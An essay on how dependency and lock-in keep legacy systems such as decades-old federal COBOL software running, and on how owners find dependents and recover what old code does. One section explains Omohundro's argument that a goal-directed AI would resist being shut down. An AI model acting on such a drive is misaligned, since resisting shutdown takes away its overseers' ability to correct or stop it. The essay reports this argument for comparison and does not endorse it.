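# How dependency and lock-in keep legacy software running

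## Why old software stays in use

A legacy system is software still in use although its owner would prefer to replace or retire it. Governments and banks run many of them. Some stay in use because nobody has found the money for a replacement. Others are harder to replace because so many programs and people rely on them that nobody can remove them safely.

The US Department of Defense has been trying for a quarter of a century to retire a system from 1964 that it uses to administer and pay its contracts with domestic and foreign suppliers. In March 2000 the department announced that it would retire the system in October 2002, and in August it assembled a team to convert the work and close the system out. It missed the date because, officials say, existing technologies and architectures had trouble supporting the system's complex functions. The department drew up another plan in 2015 but never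 funded it. The system still has more than 13,000 users and no retirement date, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), which calls it System 3 and withholds its name for security reasons.

Much of System 3 is in COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language), which dates from 1959 and became the first high-level programming language widely used for business. In a high-level language, programmers write statements close to ordinary words, such as an instruction to MULTIPLY one quantity BY another, and another program translates them into machine instructions. COBOL is used mainly for business records (payrolls, accounts, insurance claims) on mainframes, the large central computers that organisations use to process transactions in bulk. The rest of System 3 is in assembly language, which is much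 closer to the machine's own instructions and typically runs only on the make of computer it was written for.

Anyone who wants to remove System 3 has to deal with its dependents, which are the programs, organisations and people whose work fails or worsens if the system goes away or changes. A dependent program reaches the system through an interface, which is any part of the system that other programs call or read, documented or not. A dependent's switching cost is the money and risk involved in moving it to a replacement. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep people on a system they would not choose if they were starting now.

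Official definitions of "legacy" differ from the one above. Since 2017, US law has defined a legacy system as one that is outdated or obsolete. The Department of Defense uses the term only for systems it will retire within three years. System 3 has no retirement date, so it seems not to qualify. In January 2024, the department's inspector general asked it to reconsider its definition.

### The federal audits

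For the 2025 audit, GAO asked 24 large agencies to name the systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69. GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, for a maximum of 100 points. It gave ten points to a system more than fifty years old, five for a legacy programming language, and ten for security holes the agency was not addressing. Eleven systems scored between 51 and 60, and the rest between 9 and 48. The eleven are 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight use outdated languages, and seven have known security vulnerabilities that only modernisation can remove.

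Old software often runs on new hardware. System 3's oldest hardware was two years old, and a tax-processing system from 1973 ran on hardware bought within the previous six months. Agencies replace the computers with little difficulty, but they cannot replace the software and whatever connects to it.

Two features of the scoring limit what the ranking can show. The agencies chose the candidates and supplied the data themselves. The scale also gives no points for the number of other systems connected to the one under review, though it does for users, operating costs and importance to the agency's mission. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reports "no direct end users" for a tax file it has run since 1965, though it relies on that file to process returns. Many other systems can depend on a system like this even if it has few users.

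GAO did the same exercise in 2019, choosing ten systems from a list of 65. By February 2025, the agencies had finished modernising three of the ten, and 28 of the 65. The three were 14, 17 and 34 years old in 2019, and none of the five systems on the list of ten that were older than these is finished. The sample is too small to establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if systems get harder to remove as they age. Two of the unfinished systems are also on GAO's 2025 list of eleven. The Indian Health Service has moved the completion date for its patient-record system from 2030 to 2035. The Bureau of Reclamation, which uses its system to operate dams and power plants remotely, has moved its date from 2020 to August 2027, after dismissing a contractor for non-performance.

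GAO asked Congress to consider requiring modernisation plans by law, but notes that Congress had not acted as of February 2026. In April 2026, U.S. House members from both parties introduced the *Legacy IT Reduction Act of 2026* (H.R. 8408) (FedScoop, 2026). It would give agencies one year to list their legacy systems and two years to plan for them. It exempts national security systems, authorises no new money and would lapse after six years. The White House budget office would have to consider asking agencies whether each legacy system connects to a newer one, but could decide against it. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Policy Soup's tracking page, *H.R. 8408 (119th) Legislative Design*. The funding is in a separate bill, H.R. 2985, which concerns the government's Technology Modernization Fund. A House committee approved that bill in February 2026, and the Congressional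 Budget Office expects it to add $300 million of spending by 2036 (CBO, 2026).

### How much COBOL there is

Articles about legacy software tend to repeat two figures that are not based on a count: that hundreds of billions of lines of COBOL are still in use, and that COBOL handles 95 percent of ATM transactions.

Estimates of the world's total lines of COBOL are extrapolated from surveys. The Stack reported a total of more than 800 billion lines, compared with the 220 billion it credits to Reuters in 2017. Micro Focus, a COBOL vendor, commissioned the survey behind the new figure. According to IT Jungle (2022), the pollsters took respondents' own estimates of how much COBOL they had, weighted them by how certain the respondents felt, and scaled them up using estimates of the size of each market. In September 2021, the Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, had presented a total of 250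 billion, also an extrapolation. Its organisers had looked for respondents in mainframe user groups and a Facebook group for COBOL programmers, according to TechChannel's *COBOL Survey Results Prove Pervasiveness, Value and a Bright Future*. The amount of COBOL did not triple in the about five months between the two results, so at least one of the methods is badly off. Fortune (2023) later cited a range of 220 to 800 billion from the IT company OpenText, which roughly covers all the earlier totals.

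The figure of 220 billion also predates 2017. A blog post, *220 Billion Lines of COBOL?*, criticized it in August 2009, and its writer remembered vendors quoting 30 billion in earlier years. Cobsolete, a blog hostile to COBOL, has the most complete history of the popular figures and traces most of them to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by the research firm DataPro. Gartner bought DataPro that year, which is why the figures are usually attributed to Gartner.

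On Cobsolete's account the line total began with a misreading:

1. Gartner projected in 1995 that repairing the Y2K date bug would cost a dollar a line, or $300 billion.
2. Readers took this to mean that the world contained 300 billion lines of code.
3. Somebody then applied COBOL's 50 to 60 percent share of mainframe software to the whole, which gives 150 to 180 billion lines.

Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021), an anonymous submission, gives nearly the same account but attributes the line total to the DataPro survey itself. The two accounts are similar enough that they may share an author, and neither reproduces the survey. The misreading is plausible, but it is one critic's reconstruction.

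Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* attributes the 95 percent figure for ATMs to companies that keep COBOL systems working. IBM (2024), which sells the mainframes, repeats it and also claims that COBOL systems generate more than $3 billion of commerce a day. A Reuters article, reprinted as Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), gives the daily amount as $3 trillion. Cobsolete guesses that the 95 percent originally came from the DataPro survey, in which nineteen of about twenty card-processing firms used their mainframes for that work.

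A lot of COBOL is still running, some of it in very important systems, but nobody knows the total to within a factor of three. The federal audit is better evidence because agencies reported on particular systems. They listed a legacy programming language for fewer than half of the 69 systems, so a system can evidently become hard to replace without being written in COBOL.

### The dependency loop

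IBM argues that translating COBOL into a newer language addresses almost none of the difficulty of replacing it, which lies in everything the application runs on and integrates with. IBM has an obvious interest in saying so, and the Department of Defense is taking the opposite approach by testing automated translation on System 3. But the audit gives some support to IBM's point about integration, because its cases together form a loop of dependencies.

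Lock-in begins when other systems come to depend on one that works and holds the official record, because reading the existing record is easier than building and maintaining a second one. The Department of Energy's System 4 holds personal data on all the department's employees and contractor staff. Key applications in several other systems are built around it or exchange data with it, and payroll depends on it both before and after each run. The Department of Agriculture's System 1, which dates from 1983, handles personnel and pay for Agriculture and other federal agencies.

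Each system that depends on old software makes that software harder to remove, because somebody has to move the dependent system, rewrite it or do without it. The Department of Energy could not say what System 4 alone costs to run, because its figure includes two other applications interwoven with it. The department is now moving several heavily connected functions to a new platform, which it expects to finish in December 2026, and will formally plan for the remaining functions and dependent systems only after that. Sometimes the dependents are outside the owner's control. The Indian Health Service expects to spend between $4.0 billion and $5.9 billion on a replacement, and says the completion date depends on how many tribal and urban Indian organisations take part.

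High costs lead owners to put off removing old software. System 3 costs the Defense Contract Management Agency, one of the two bodies that run it, $8.7 million a year. Modernising it would cost $60 to $90 million and save between $870,000 and $2.6 million a year, so at best the savings would take 23 years to cover the cost. There are other reasons to modernise, most importantly security, but an official with a fixed budget and more urgent business can justify delaying it year after year.

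While an organisation delays replacing an old system, it keeps adding work that depends on that system, which makes replacement harder and leads to more delay. Since 2002 the Department of Defense has made significant changes to System 3 to keep up with new policies and regulations, and any replacement will have to reproduce them. Banks have also built on old systems, and the Reuters article describes mobile apps, written in modern languages, that have to work with account systems from the 1970s and 1980s. Meanwhile, the people who understand the old code leave. The average age of System 3's developers and technical experts is above 60.

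This result is called entrenchment, meaning that the cost of removing a system grows as more comes to depend on it. The audit does not measure entrenchment directly, since GAO did not count one system's dependents year after year, and the steps above come from different agencies. Dependency also does not explain every case. The Environmental Protection Agency's radiation-monitoring system has 54 users and would cost $2.5 million to modernise, and the agency's own plan attributes its condition to years of underfunding. Agencies can also break the loop, as the 28 finished modernisations show, but the loop explains why waiting so often makes modernisation harder, even when everyone involved wants the old system gone.

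### Entrenchment without a drive

People's decisions keep the software in use at each step of this loop. A programmer decides to read from the old record, a manager decides that moving forty connected programs is too risky this year, and a budget office funds something else. System 3 itself only processes payments to contractors, and it needs no goal of its own to stay in use.

A drive, by contrast, is a system's disposition to act so as to keep itself running. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the standard argument for expecting one. It concerns a system that has a goal, can foresee the results of its actions and picks the action that serves the goal best. For nearly any goal, such a system will rate its own shutdown as a bad outcome, because it will achieve less of the goal once it is switched off. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot,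 which can't play chess after it is destroyed. The system will therefore choose actions that prevent its shutdown, although nobody gave it survival as a goal. Omohundro expects this tendency unless the designers deliberately build the system otherwise. The argument applies only to systems that can represent their own shutdown and do something about it, which a payroll program cannot do.

If an engineer found everything that depends on System 3 and moved it elsewhere, the old program could be shut down without anyone noticing. The chess robot, if Omohundro is right, would resist being shut down even if nobody relied on it, and removing it safely would mean changing its goals or limiting what it can do.

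*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, presents an influential picture of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task, rather than a single agent with far-reaching goals of its own. Even if Drexler is right that such services need not have a drive to preserve themselves, people could still find them very hard to remove. System 3 has no such drive either, and the Department of Defense is more than twenty years past its deadline for retiring it.

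## Finding out who depends on a system

Before anyone can shut down a system like System 3, somebody has to list the programs and people that use it. The owner usually has a list, but it is nearly always too short because it contains only the dependents the owner has heard from, such as teams that asked for an account or complained the last time something broke. A program can often read a shared file or call an interface without anyone recording it. The programmer who wrote it may have left years ago, and the people who run it now may not know what it reads. An undeclared dependent is one that the system's owner does not know about.

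Google keeps its code in a single shared repository and can query the dependencies inside it, so it has much more information about them than most organisations do. Yet in its published chapter on deprecation (announcing that something which still works will be withdrawn), Google reports that some of its teams do not know they depend on an obsolete system.

### Hyrum's law

An owner who knows every user may still not know what those users rely on. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, spent five years improving the company's core C++ libraries and found that even the simplest change could break some distant system. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, the owner's promises about it stop mattering, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". A colleague named this Hyrum's law.

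Observable behaviour includes much that isn't in any manual. If a service happens to return customer records in alphabetical order, some programmer will notice and leave out the step that sorts them. If the service always answers within a tenth of a second, somebody will write a program that gives up after half a second. If it reports a missing record with the words "not found", another program will search the message for those words and fail when somebody improves the wording.

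Programs come to rely on bugs as well. If a service has always reported totals one cent too low, a program that adds the cent back will be wrong as soon as the owner fixes the service. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research, lists bug fixes among the changes that break other people's programs without the maintainer expecting it. Many of the breaking changes that maintainers do expect are also changes in behaviour. Kong and colleagues studied changes that maintainers on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, had marked as breaking, and classed 68.1 percent of them as changes in behaviour, according to *Who Broke Me?* (2026).

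With enough users, Hyrum's law follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a system has 5,000 users, and each relies on a given quirk with probability 0.001. The chance that nobody relies on it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the chance that at least one user does is about 99 percent. With 100 users it would be under 10 percent, which is one reason systems with few users are easier to change. The law makes a stronger claim, that all of a system's observable behaviors will have dependents. If the system had 100 such quirks, the chance that every one had a dependent would be only about 51 percent with 5,000 users, but over 99 percent with 10,000.

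This calculation assumes that users are independent, but often they aren't, because they copy code from the same tutorial or reach the system through the same library. If the 5,000 users came in 50 groups of 100, and everyone in a group shared the same code, the chance that anybody relied on the quirk would fall to about 5 percent. If somebody did rely on it, though, changing it would break at least 100 users at once. The expected number of broken users is five in both cases, so clustering makes breakages rarer but larger. The figure of 0.001 is also invented, and the true one must vary a lot from quirk to quirk.

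Real usage is patchier than the law suggests. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) examined how 50 dependent projects used each of several libraries. On average, the 50 projects together used only 16 percent of a library's methods (the named operations that outside code can call). Many of the methods they used had only one user. For example, they used 1,308 methods of Apache HttpComponents Client, a library for sending web requests, and 1,085 of those had a single user. An owner who consulted ten of the 50 projects at random would, on average, miss the only user of about four-fifths of those 1,085 methods.

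### Searching code, reading logs and asking people

Searching code for calls to the system takes little effort and disturbs nobody. In *Understanding API Usage and Testing*, Zaki and Cadar (2025) studied 21 C libraries and 3,061 programs that use them, searching the programs' text for the names of the libraries' functions. On ten programs, they compared this search with a tool that parses code the way a compiler does. In seven of the ten, the text search found all the library functions that the tool found, and in the other three it found at least 93 percent of them. It missed calls that shared a line with a comment, and functions that one piece of code passed to another instead of calling directly.

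The compiler-based tool can also miss code that the standard build leaves out. In the web server Lighttpd, the text search reported 37 functions that the tool did not, almost all of them in such code. Zaki and Cadar counted these as errors in the search but conceded that one could argue otherwise. An owner about to remove a function would want to know about them, since somebody may be building the program with different settings.

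Code search works well on code that the owner can see, but it misses everything else. Zaki and Cadar used a database of public projects, which would not include a bank's private programs or a script on an accountant's laptop. A search also shows that a program calls a function, but not which of the function's behaviours the program relies on. According to *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025), tools that read code without running it are good at detecting changes to a function's name or form, but can't reliably detect breaking changes in behaviour.

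An access log records the calls a system actually received, including calls from code that nobody could search. Browser makers keep similar counts for web features. The main weakness of a log is that it covers a limited period. If a job runs once a year, on a date unrelated to when the log starts, a 90-day log has about a 25 percent chance of including it. For three such jobs on unrelated dates, the chance of including all three is 1.5 percent. Real dates are less random, which can make matters worse. A log that runs from June to August will never include a job that runs each January. Logging for a full year catches the annual jobs, but not a recovery program that runs only after a disaster.

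A log also identifies only the immediate caller, which may be passing the results on to others. *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, by the company that ran the npm registry, says that private individuals keep several thousand copies of the registry, which update within seconds. npm's own download count presumably excludes packages installed from those copies. OpenSSF's *package deletion policies*, guidance from an industry group on open-source security, warns that people can also inflate download figures and recommends combining them with other criteria.

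Asking users is the best way to learn why a known dependent needs the system and what it would take to move it, but it is a poor way to find unknown dependents. The owner can write only to people already on a list, and some of them will answer wrongly because they don't know what their own software calls. Warnings built into the software reach more people, but Google finds that they accumulate until engineers ignore them. If library A uses library B, and B uses an obsolete library C, the warning about C appears to someone building A, who may be unable to fix it. In *Automating Product Deprecation*, Shackleton says Meta has built tools that show engineers how code and data are used, so that a decision to delete something depends less on anyone's memory.

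### Short outages and switching the system off

An outage can reveal a dependent that nobody suspected. In the weeks and months before a planned removal of a system at Google, the responsible team often runs a series of announced outages, each longer than the last, and watches what breaks. The affected teams can then prepare for the removal or ask for a later date. Google's engineers also occasionally rename internal parts of a library that outsiders are not supposed to use, to see whose programs stop working.

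Longer outages reveal more dependents, as longer logs do, because they cover more of the times when dependents use the system. Suppose a job uses the system for 20 minutes every night, at a time the system's owner does not know. A one-hour outage at a random time of day has about a 6 percent chance of overlapping with the job. An eight-hour outage has about a 35 percent chance, and a full day's outage is certain to overlap. Almost any outage short enough for users to tolerate will miss an annual job. It will also fail to reveal a program that keeps a copy of the last answer it received, or that retries until the system comes back.

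The last resort is to switch the system off and wait for complaints, which engineers call a scream test. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, regards complaints as a mechanism that every project with users already has, and thinks they usually arrive quickly. That is plausible for a program that crashes in front of somebody, but less so for a monthly report that silently omits one region's figures, because somebody has to notice the failure, trace it to the missing system and know whom to tell. An owner who relies on complaints should therefore keep the system ready to restart for the length of the longest work cycle that might need it, which in many organisations is a year.

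It makes sense to use the methods in roughly this order, because an outage does less harm once searches and logs have found most of the dependents. Code search requires access to the code, and logging has to run for long enough. An outage can be started without either, but it finds dependents by making them fail.

### The removal of left-pad

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu did something close to a scream test on thousands of projects at once, without giving notice. JavaScript programmers routinely download small packages of other people's code from the npm registry, and those packages often require further packages. Koçulu had published one called kik. The messaging company Kik wanted the name, and when the two sides could not agree, npm gave it to the company. On 22 March Koçulu removed kik and 272 other packages from the registry. One of them was left-pad, which adds spaces or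 zeros to the left side of text, according to a press report reprinted in *How One Developer Broke Node, Babel, and Thousands of Projects* (Tsai, 2016).

Shortly after 2:30 that afternoon, Pacific time, npm began to see hundreds of failures a minute. Many of the programmers affected had never chosen to use left-pad. A package called line-numbers required it, and other software required line-numbers, directly or through further packages. That software included Babel, which translates code from one version of JavaScript to another, and the text editor Atom. If one package in such a chain is missing, the whole installation can fail. *I've liberated my modules* (2016), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter, quotes a Kik manager as saying that the company's own builds had failed because a tool they used relied on left-pad through a long chain of dependencies.

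Within ten minutes, another programmer, Cameron Westland, published a functionally identical left-pad. He could do this because the code was open source and npm let anyone take over an abandoned name. He had to give it a new version number, 1.0.0, because npm did not allow anyone to reuse an old one. The failures continued because line-numbers explicitly required version 0.0.3. At 4:05 npm announced that it would restore the original from a backup, which it had never done before, and it finished by 4:55. The disruption lasted two and a half hours. Without the backup, somebody would have had to change line-numbers and everything else that required the old version.

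npm could have found these dependents by following the chain of dependencies before it allowed the removal, since the maintainers of line-numbers had publicly declared that it needed left-pad. But npm's rules did not require anyone to look. npm changed the rules the following week. Authors could still remove a version less than 24 hours old, but to remove an older one they had to ask npm's support staff, who would check whether the removal would break other installations and refuse if it would. In that case, the author could hand the package to someone else or persuade the owners of dependent packages to change them.

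Some users responded by publishing packages that depended on every package in the registry, so that each one would have a dependent. npm announced in *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) that it was deleting them. A rule that counts declared dependents is only as reliable as the declarations, and these were deliberately meaningless.

In January 2020 npm (2020) let authors remove an older package without asking if no other package in the public registry depended on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it had a single owner. The company said it chose 300 from experience. Under its current policy, npm keeps these conditions and recommends that authors whose packages do not meet them attach a warning and leave the packages available.

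The conditions would have protected left-pad but do not protect every user. When npm introduced the 2016 rules, it gave the example of a consultancy whose private applications use a package that no public package requires. It does not count those applications as dependents. The download limit gives such users some protection, but only if enough of them download the package in the week that npm counts. A company that installs the package once a year has about a 2 percent chance of doing so in that week, and its one download would hardly affect the total.

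### Planned outages of Chubby

Google has also used outages on Chubby, a service it did not intend to remove. Chubby is a lock service, which lets programs on different computers agree on which of them may do something at a given moment, and it also stores small amounts of data. Burrows (2006) reports in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that Chubby's designers put availability ahead of speed, and that by 2006 several copies were each serving tens of thousands of clients at once.

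The version of Chubby that ran across several regions failed so rarely that other teams built services on the assumption that it would never fail. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that the public could see. Google had promised less than constant availability in Chubby's service level objective, a target for how much of the time it should be available. Hyrum's law applies to reliability too. As Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains, users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the stated target.

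Google responded by keeping Chubby's availability close to its target. If no real failure has pulled availability below the target in a quarter, the engineers deliberately take the service down. A target of 99.9 percent, for example, would allow about 130 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. A team that has wrongly assumed Chubby will always be available discovers the mistake within months, while the people who wrote the code probably still remember it.

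The drawback of deliberately making a working service fail is that programs that cannot cope with the outage will break, and their users may suffer. Every team that depends on Chubby also has to build and test a way to work without it temporarily. Google evidently prefers this to a surprise failure later, though it gives no figures comparing the two. The Bureau of Reclamation could hardly shut down the system it uses to operate dams for the same purpose.

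Planned outages give a service's owner a better list of dependents and some confidence that a short interruption during a later move will not be a disaster. They do not make the service much easier to remove, because a program adapted to tolerate an hour without Chubby may still need a lock from it eventually.

A system's owner can use gentler methods to stop people relying on more than the owner has promised. Google suggests throttling some requests, or designing a service so that it does not run faster when few people are using it. Feathers describes a programmer who designed new interfaces so that nobody could depend on the order of the fields. These measures are easiest to introduce before a service has users, so they are little help to someone who has inherited a forty-year-old payroll system.

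### Undeclared consumers of machine-learning models

The same problem occurs in machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, an early account published in 2015 by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls systems "undeclared consumers" if they take a model's predictions as input without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. Suppose a shop has a model that estimates how likely each customer is to buy something and writes the estimates to a log. Another team finds the log and uses it to decide who gets a discount. The team does not have to ask permission, and Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under deadline pressure take whatever signal is most convenient.

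Improving the model can cause problems for the discount team. If the model's estimates were too high, the team will have set its threshold to suit them. When the model's owners correct the estimates, fewer customers qualify for a discount, and neither team may know why. The discounts can also affect the model, because they change what customers buy and the model learns from their purchases. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop.

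Such consumers are harder to find than programs that call a function. Compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common. A search for calls to the shop's model would miss the discount program, which only reads a file. Models also make Hyrum's law more troublesome because of what Sculley and colleagues call the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A programmer can often fix one function without changing the others, but changing one input to a model may alter how it uses all the rest, and so alter predictions that nobody meant to change.

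The paper draws on its authors' experience at Google and does not count undeclared consumers, and no one seems to have published a count since. Later studies have measured a related kind of dependence. Montandon and colleagues, whose work is also summarised in *Who Broke Me?*, found that changes to default settings in Scikit-Learn, a popular machine-learning library, affected 35 percent of the programs they analysed. A program that accepts a default relies on a value its author may never have looked at. But those programs call the library openly, so a code search would find them. The result supports the claim that people rely on behaviour they did not choose, but it does not measure how often unknown systems read a model's output.

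Sculley and colleagues recommend controlling access from the start, so that a system has to identify itself before it can read a model's predictions. They also describe a tool that lets engineers label data sources and automatically checks that every dependency has a label. Either measure gives the owner a much better list of direct consumers than memory would. But an approved consumer can still write the predictions to its own file, where another team can find them.

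## Finding out what an old system does

Once the owner of an old system knows who depends on it, somebody has to work out what it does for them, because a replacement must do the same or force them to change. The code contains every instruction the computer follows, but rarely the reason a programmer wrote it. A newcomer often can't tell from the code whether an odd instruction implements a legal rule, works around a fault in a machine the organisation no longer has, or is a mistake. Even a mistake may have to stay, because other programs have probably come to rely on it, as Hyrum's law predicts.

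### What the programmers knew

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work. He called this understanding a theory, using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code is the way it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. Naur thought documents could never fully record this knowledge, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations, which nobody can reduce to rules.

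His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several important cases it still proposed patches that made no use of facilities already in the compiler and described at length in the documents. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

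In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running and producing useful results. Many legacy systems are dead or dying in this sense. Naur argued that a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone, and he advised discarding the code and letting the new team solve the problem from scratch.

Naur's evidence that a program's theory can't be recovered is weak, since it consists of a couple of cases that he or his acquaintances had seen. He allowed that a team might revive a program at high cost and end up with a theory that differs from the original. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to replace the program. His advice to start afresh is riskier when a system has many dependents, because a team that works only from the stated problem will leave out whatever the old program does that nobody mentioned.

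Old code is also hard to read because generations of programmers have amended it. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described this process in his laws of software evolution. He began publishing them in 1974 and had eight by 1996. The law of continuing change holds that people must keep adapting a program they use in the real world, or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity holds that such a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent it.

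Researchers have tested Lehman's laws mostly on open-source programs, whose history anyone can download. The law of continuing change has held up well, although researchers tend to choose programs that somebody is still maintaining, which biases the results in its favour. Results on the law of increasing complexity are mixed. Godfrey and Tu found in 2000 that the Linux kernel's growth was accelerating, although Lehman's work had led them to expect complexity to slow it. Israeli and Feitelson examined 810 versions of Linux in 2010 and found that the average complexity of a function had fallen, mainly because programmers kept adding small functions. The law is hard to refute because it says that complexity rises unless programmers work to reduce it, so its defenders can attribute any fall to that work.

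Linux has thousands of contributors, so it is a poor guide to a payroll system with a handful of maintainers and no budget for cleaning up the code. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) describes the more typical situation, in which programmers have changed a COBOL system extensively to meet new business needs and run on new hardware, without help from its original developers. Naur and Lehman would both expect the code to become obscure under these conditions.

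### A payment routine

Suppose an agency uses this invented COBOL routine to calculate monthly pensions:

```
COMPUTE MONTHLY-PAY = ANNUAL-PAY / 12
IF SCHEME-CODE = 47 AND PAY-MONTH = 12
    ADD 25.00 TO MONTHLY-PAY
END-IF
```

The MONTHLY-PAY field holds two decimal places. COBOL drops any further digits unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED, so someone with a pension of $10,400 a year gets $866.66 a month instead of $866.67. Over a year that comes to $10,399.92, and each January another program pays out the missing eight cents. The routine also adds an undocumented $25 to December payments in scheme 47.

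The code doesn't show whether ROUNDED is missing because a regulation tells the agency to ignore fractions of a cent or because the programmer forgot it. If the programmer forgot it, somebody may have written the January program to correct the totals without touching the routine, and that program would now rely on the mistake. The code also doesn't show whether the $25 is a Christmas bonus from a legal settlement or a temporary correction that nobody removed.

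A careful literal translation into Java, the usual replacement language, would preserve both behaviours. Java's exact decimal type requires an explicit choice of rounding for a division like this one, and the familiar choice, rounding to the nearest cent, is wrong here. The translation also would not help the agency understand the $25. Programmers call Java translated line by line from COBOL "JOBOL", and *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarising COBOL code, describes it as verbose and hard to maintain.

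A clean rewrite would be easier to read, but it could pay the wrong amounts. A programmer working from a regulation that promises one-twelfth of the pension each month would probably round to the nearest cent, and the pensioner would receive $10,400.04 over the year. The January program would calculate a remainder of minus four cents. If it stores that in a field without a sign, COBOL will drop the minus and the program will pay out four cents more. The programmer would probably also never hear of scheme 47, so its members would lose $25.

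Tests against recorded outputs run the new program on old inputs and compare the results with what the old program produced. They would quickly expose the wrong rounding, because the two methods give different payments for about half of all annual amounts. Twenty recorded payments chosen at random would have less than one chance in a million of missing it. They would miss the $25 unless the recordings included a December payment in scheme 47. The tests also can't establish which behaviour is right. If the agency has been unlawfully dropping fractions for forty years, a new program that passes every test will drop them too.

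### Recovering the knowledge

Working out what an old system does usually starts with an inventory of the programs, the files and tables they use, the schedule they run on, and the record layouts they share. For each program, engineers need to find the source code that matches the running version, since somebody may have changed one without the other. The scheduler's records can show which programs have not run for years. Engineers can skip these, which saves a lot of reading, unless they are kept for disaster recovery.

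The engineers then trace data through the system, often backwards from an output that others depend on. In the pension example, tracing back from the payments file would lead them to the routine and to the place where the agency assigns scheme codes. Tracing forward from the routine would lead them to the January program. COBOL makes this harder because it allows the same storage to have two names and two layouts, so an instruction that changes a value under one name can silently change it under the other.

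By this stage the engineers know enough to ask the remaining staff good questions. "Why does scheme 47 get $25 in December?" is more likely to jog a memory than a request to explain the pension system. The compiler developers Naur described were most useful when they reviewed concrete proposals, so it may help to show veterans a planned change and ask what it would break. Clerks and auditors may remember the reason for an exception better than programmers do. Memories can be wrong, so the engineers should check the answers against old payments where they can.

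Finally, the engineers write what Feathers calls characterisation tests, which record the system's current behaviour, whether or not it is correct. The interviews should come first because they reveal which unusual cases to record. Mistral, a French AI company that migrated scientific code for a client, built comparison tests before letting AI agents change anything. The tests compared final results and values at intermediate points that the client's engineers considered critical.

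In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors tests of this kind catch. The team, from American Express, used AI agents to translate a 33,429-line COBOL program, which they describe as production-like, into Java. They had no test data, so the agents also invented inputs and the replies that databases and other outside systems would give. A test counted only if the COBOL program behaved identically when the team reran it from a clean start. The final 849 tests covered 78.1 percent of the program's branches, the possible outcomes of its decisions. After 61 repairs, the Java matched the COBOL on all 849 tests.

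The team then planted 450 faults in the Java, one at a time, and the tests caught 47.6 percent of them. They caught every deleted write and every deleted call in the code they reached, but none of the 45 faults in rounding or precision. Ferenczi and colleagues explain that the invented inputs were seldom near the values where such faults matter. In the pension example, a test with a round figure like $12,000 a year would give exactly $1,000 a month under either rounding rule. The comparison also ignored the contents of many records the program wrote and covered only runs that ended successfully, so it could miss faults in error handling. Recordings of real payments would probably catch more rounding faults, though an owner may need to remove personal data before using them.

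The same company had already tried a related method on three smaller programs of 430 to 4,114 lines. Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, reached 91.9 percent of the branches in the internal one. The team stopped adding tests to the larger program once the tests had entered 95 percent of its paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code), so the results don't show that coverage falls as programs grow.

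### What AI adds to the analysis

On 23 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic claimed that its programming tool, Claude Code, can automate the exploration and analysis that take up most of the effort of modernising COBOL. According to AI News (2026), Anthropic says the tool can map dependencies, document workflows and identify risks, so that teams can finish in quarters instead of years. IBM's shares fell 13 percent that day, their largest one-day drop since October 2000, as Vlastelica (2026) reported in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*.

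The fall reflects investors' fears for IBM's business, but it isn't evidence that the tool works, because they were reacting to a company's description of its own product. The idea wasn't new either. IBM had introduced an AI assistant for translating COBOL into Java two and a half years earlier, according to heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems*.

IBM's chief commercial officer, Rob Thomas, replied with the company's familiar argument that translating code does not modernise the platform underneath it. That argument is about the cost of leaving the mainframe, not whether Claude Code can analyse COBOL. IBM says its own tool can do so quickly. AI News cites a customer, the National Organisation for Social Insurance, that reported cutting an eight-hour analysis to about half an hour. That figure does not show whether the analysis was accurate.

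The accuracy of an AI summary is hard to measure because old systems often have no reliable documentation to check it against. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a language model can produce a fluent summary that gets the business logic completely wrong. Models are also trained on little COBOL, because most organisations keep their COBOL code confidential. *CoSTAR* cites a figure of 0.0186 percent for COBOL's share of the programming-language text in training data.

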